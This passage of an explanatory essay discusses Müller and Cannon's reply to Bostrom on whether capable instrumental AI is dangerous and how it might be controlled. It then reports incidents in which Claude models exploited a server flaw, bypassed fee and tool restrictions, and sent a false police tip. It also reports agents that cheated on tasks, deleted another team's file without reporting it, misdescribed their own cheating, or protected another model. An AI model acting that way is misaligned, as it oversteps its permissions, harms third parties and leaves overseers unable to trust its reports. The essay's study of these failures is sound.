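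The author conceded that a machine might have a "smart" goal that conflicts with human interests. So even if the post's argument ruled out making paperclips as a goal, it would not show that all intelligent machines are safe. People would still need to find out which goals remained possible and steer machines towards the good ones.

### What Müller and Cannon concede

Müller and Cannon reject the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, but they don't think purely instrumental AI is harmless. They write that it could cause "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very great and lasting harm that need not end the human species. They add that the problem of controlling AI would then take "a very different shape".

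They don't describe the danger in that form, but they partly suggest it with the words "designed or used badly." If a machine only finds means to goals that people give it, much of the danger comes from those people. A government that wanted to crush its opponents could do harm with a planner that worked exactly as intended. Preventing this would depend on who can use the machine as well as how its engineers specify its goal.

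How much the control problem changes also depends on how widely the machine can search for means. A program that can only consider chess moves is easy to contain, but one that can consider bribery, copying itself and disabling alarms might escape its owners' control even if it never judged its final goal. Its owners would face much the same problem that Bostrom describes, although Müller and Cannon would not call the machine a superintelligence in the general sense.

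Müller and Cannon also say they could be wrong, and that the stakes are high enough to justify studying existential risk from AI. Their dispute with Bostrom is therefore mostly about which machines are possible and how people might lose control of them. Neither side thinks a capable machine is safe just because it doesn't count as intelligent.

### Reasoning with it, owing it something, or limiting it

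People who meet a capable machine may have to decide how to treat it before they agree on a definition of intelligence. The table lists the facts that would help with three such decisions.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can we argue it out of a harmful plan? | Whether the plan depends on a mistake, and whether the machine has any motive that our argument could appeal to |
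| Do we owe it anything? | Whether it can feel, and perhaps whether it can choose its own aims |
| How strictly should we limit it? | What it can do, what it is aiming for and how reliably it stops when told |

We can reason with almost any capable machine about how to achieve its goals. If a paperclip maximiser is about to demolish a town for scrap, its owners could tell it about a larger deposit of iron elsewhere. This might save the town for a while, but it wouldn't make the machine care about towns. Arguing about its final goal is worthwhile only if reflection could change that goal, or if the machine also has another goal, such as being fair. Even then, a machine with a reason to preserve its goal might only pretend to agree.

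On the question of rights, Deutsch thinks any mind capable of open-ended thought is a person, so he would count a reflective machine as one. But the ability to question one's aims can't be necessary for having rights, since newborn babies have rights without it. Many people think the capacity to suffer matters more. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Müller and Cannon quote, leaves open whether such a mind would have conscious experiences, though he says this could matter greatly for moral questions. So a machine might meet his definition whether or not anyone could wrong it.

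When nobody knows whether a machine would revise a harmful goal, it is safest to start by limiting what it can do. Its owners could restrict its access to money and computers and test whether it obeys an instruction to stop. They would need to do the same with a reflective machine until they knew what conclusions it was likely to reach. But if the machine could suffer or choose its own life, strict confinement might wrong it, so they would also have a reason to keep investigating.

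### Working around restrictions

Today's AI systems already pursue goals in ways their users didn't intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted improperly on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

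According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, which it could do without deciding whether Claude was intelligent.

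When Claude worked around a fee or a limit, it treated the restriction as an obstacle to its task. The police tip is harder to interpret, because a model determined to finish its task might have sent it, but so might one that mistook the website for part of a test.

The AI safety company Gray Swan measures a related problem called reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The table shows some of the rates in December 2026.

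| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low rates don't show that the best models reflect on their aims and choose honesty, because training could make a model avoid shortcuts without thinking about whether they are wrong. But the large difference between the two Google models suggests that developers can lower a high rate.

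If cleverer systems naturally corrected their conduct, we would expect them to cheat less. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested this in exercises where models had to find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs per model. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to capability, and that the researchers think it comes from training methods. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

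When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but asking a model what it did is still an unreliable way to supervise it.

None of this is good evidence of a fixed final goal. The agent that deleted the file was trying to do what its user had asked, and it might have pursued a different goal in its next task. A paperclip maximiser would seek paperclips in every task, even when its users wanted something else.

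In September 2026, Anthropic assessed more serious incidents from cybersecurity exercises. It found that Claude was only ever trying to solve the exercises, and that it sometimes tried to stop. This looks more like excessive persistence at an assigned task than devotion to a goal of its own. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely and still took offensive actions.

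In another investigation, Anthropic describes models that followed their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to influence an evaluation. These cases come closer to the paperclip maximiser because the aim didn't come from the user. Researchers would still need to find out whether the aim was final, meaning that the model pursued it for its own sake. If the model kept pursuing the aim across unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at them, that would be evidence that the aim was fixed.
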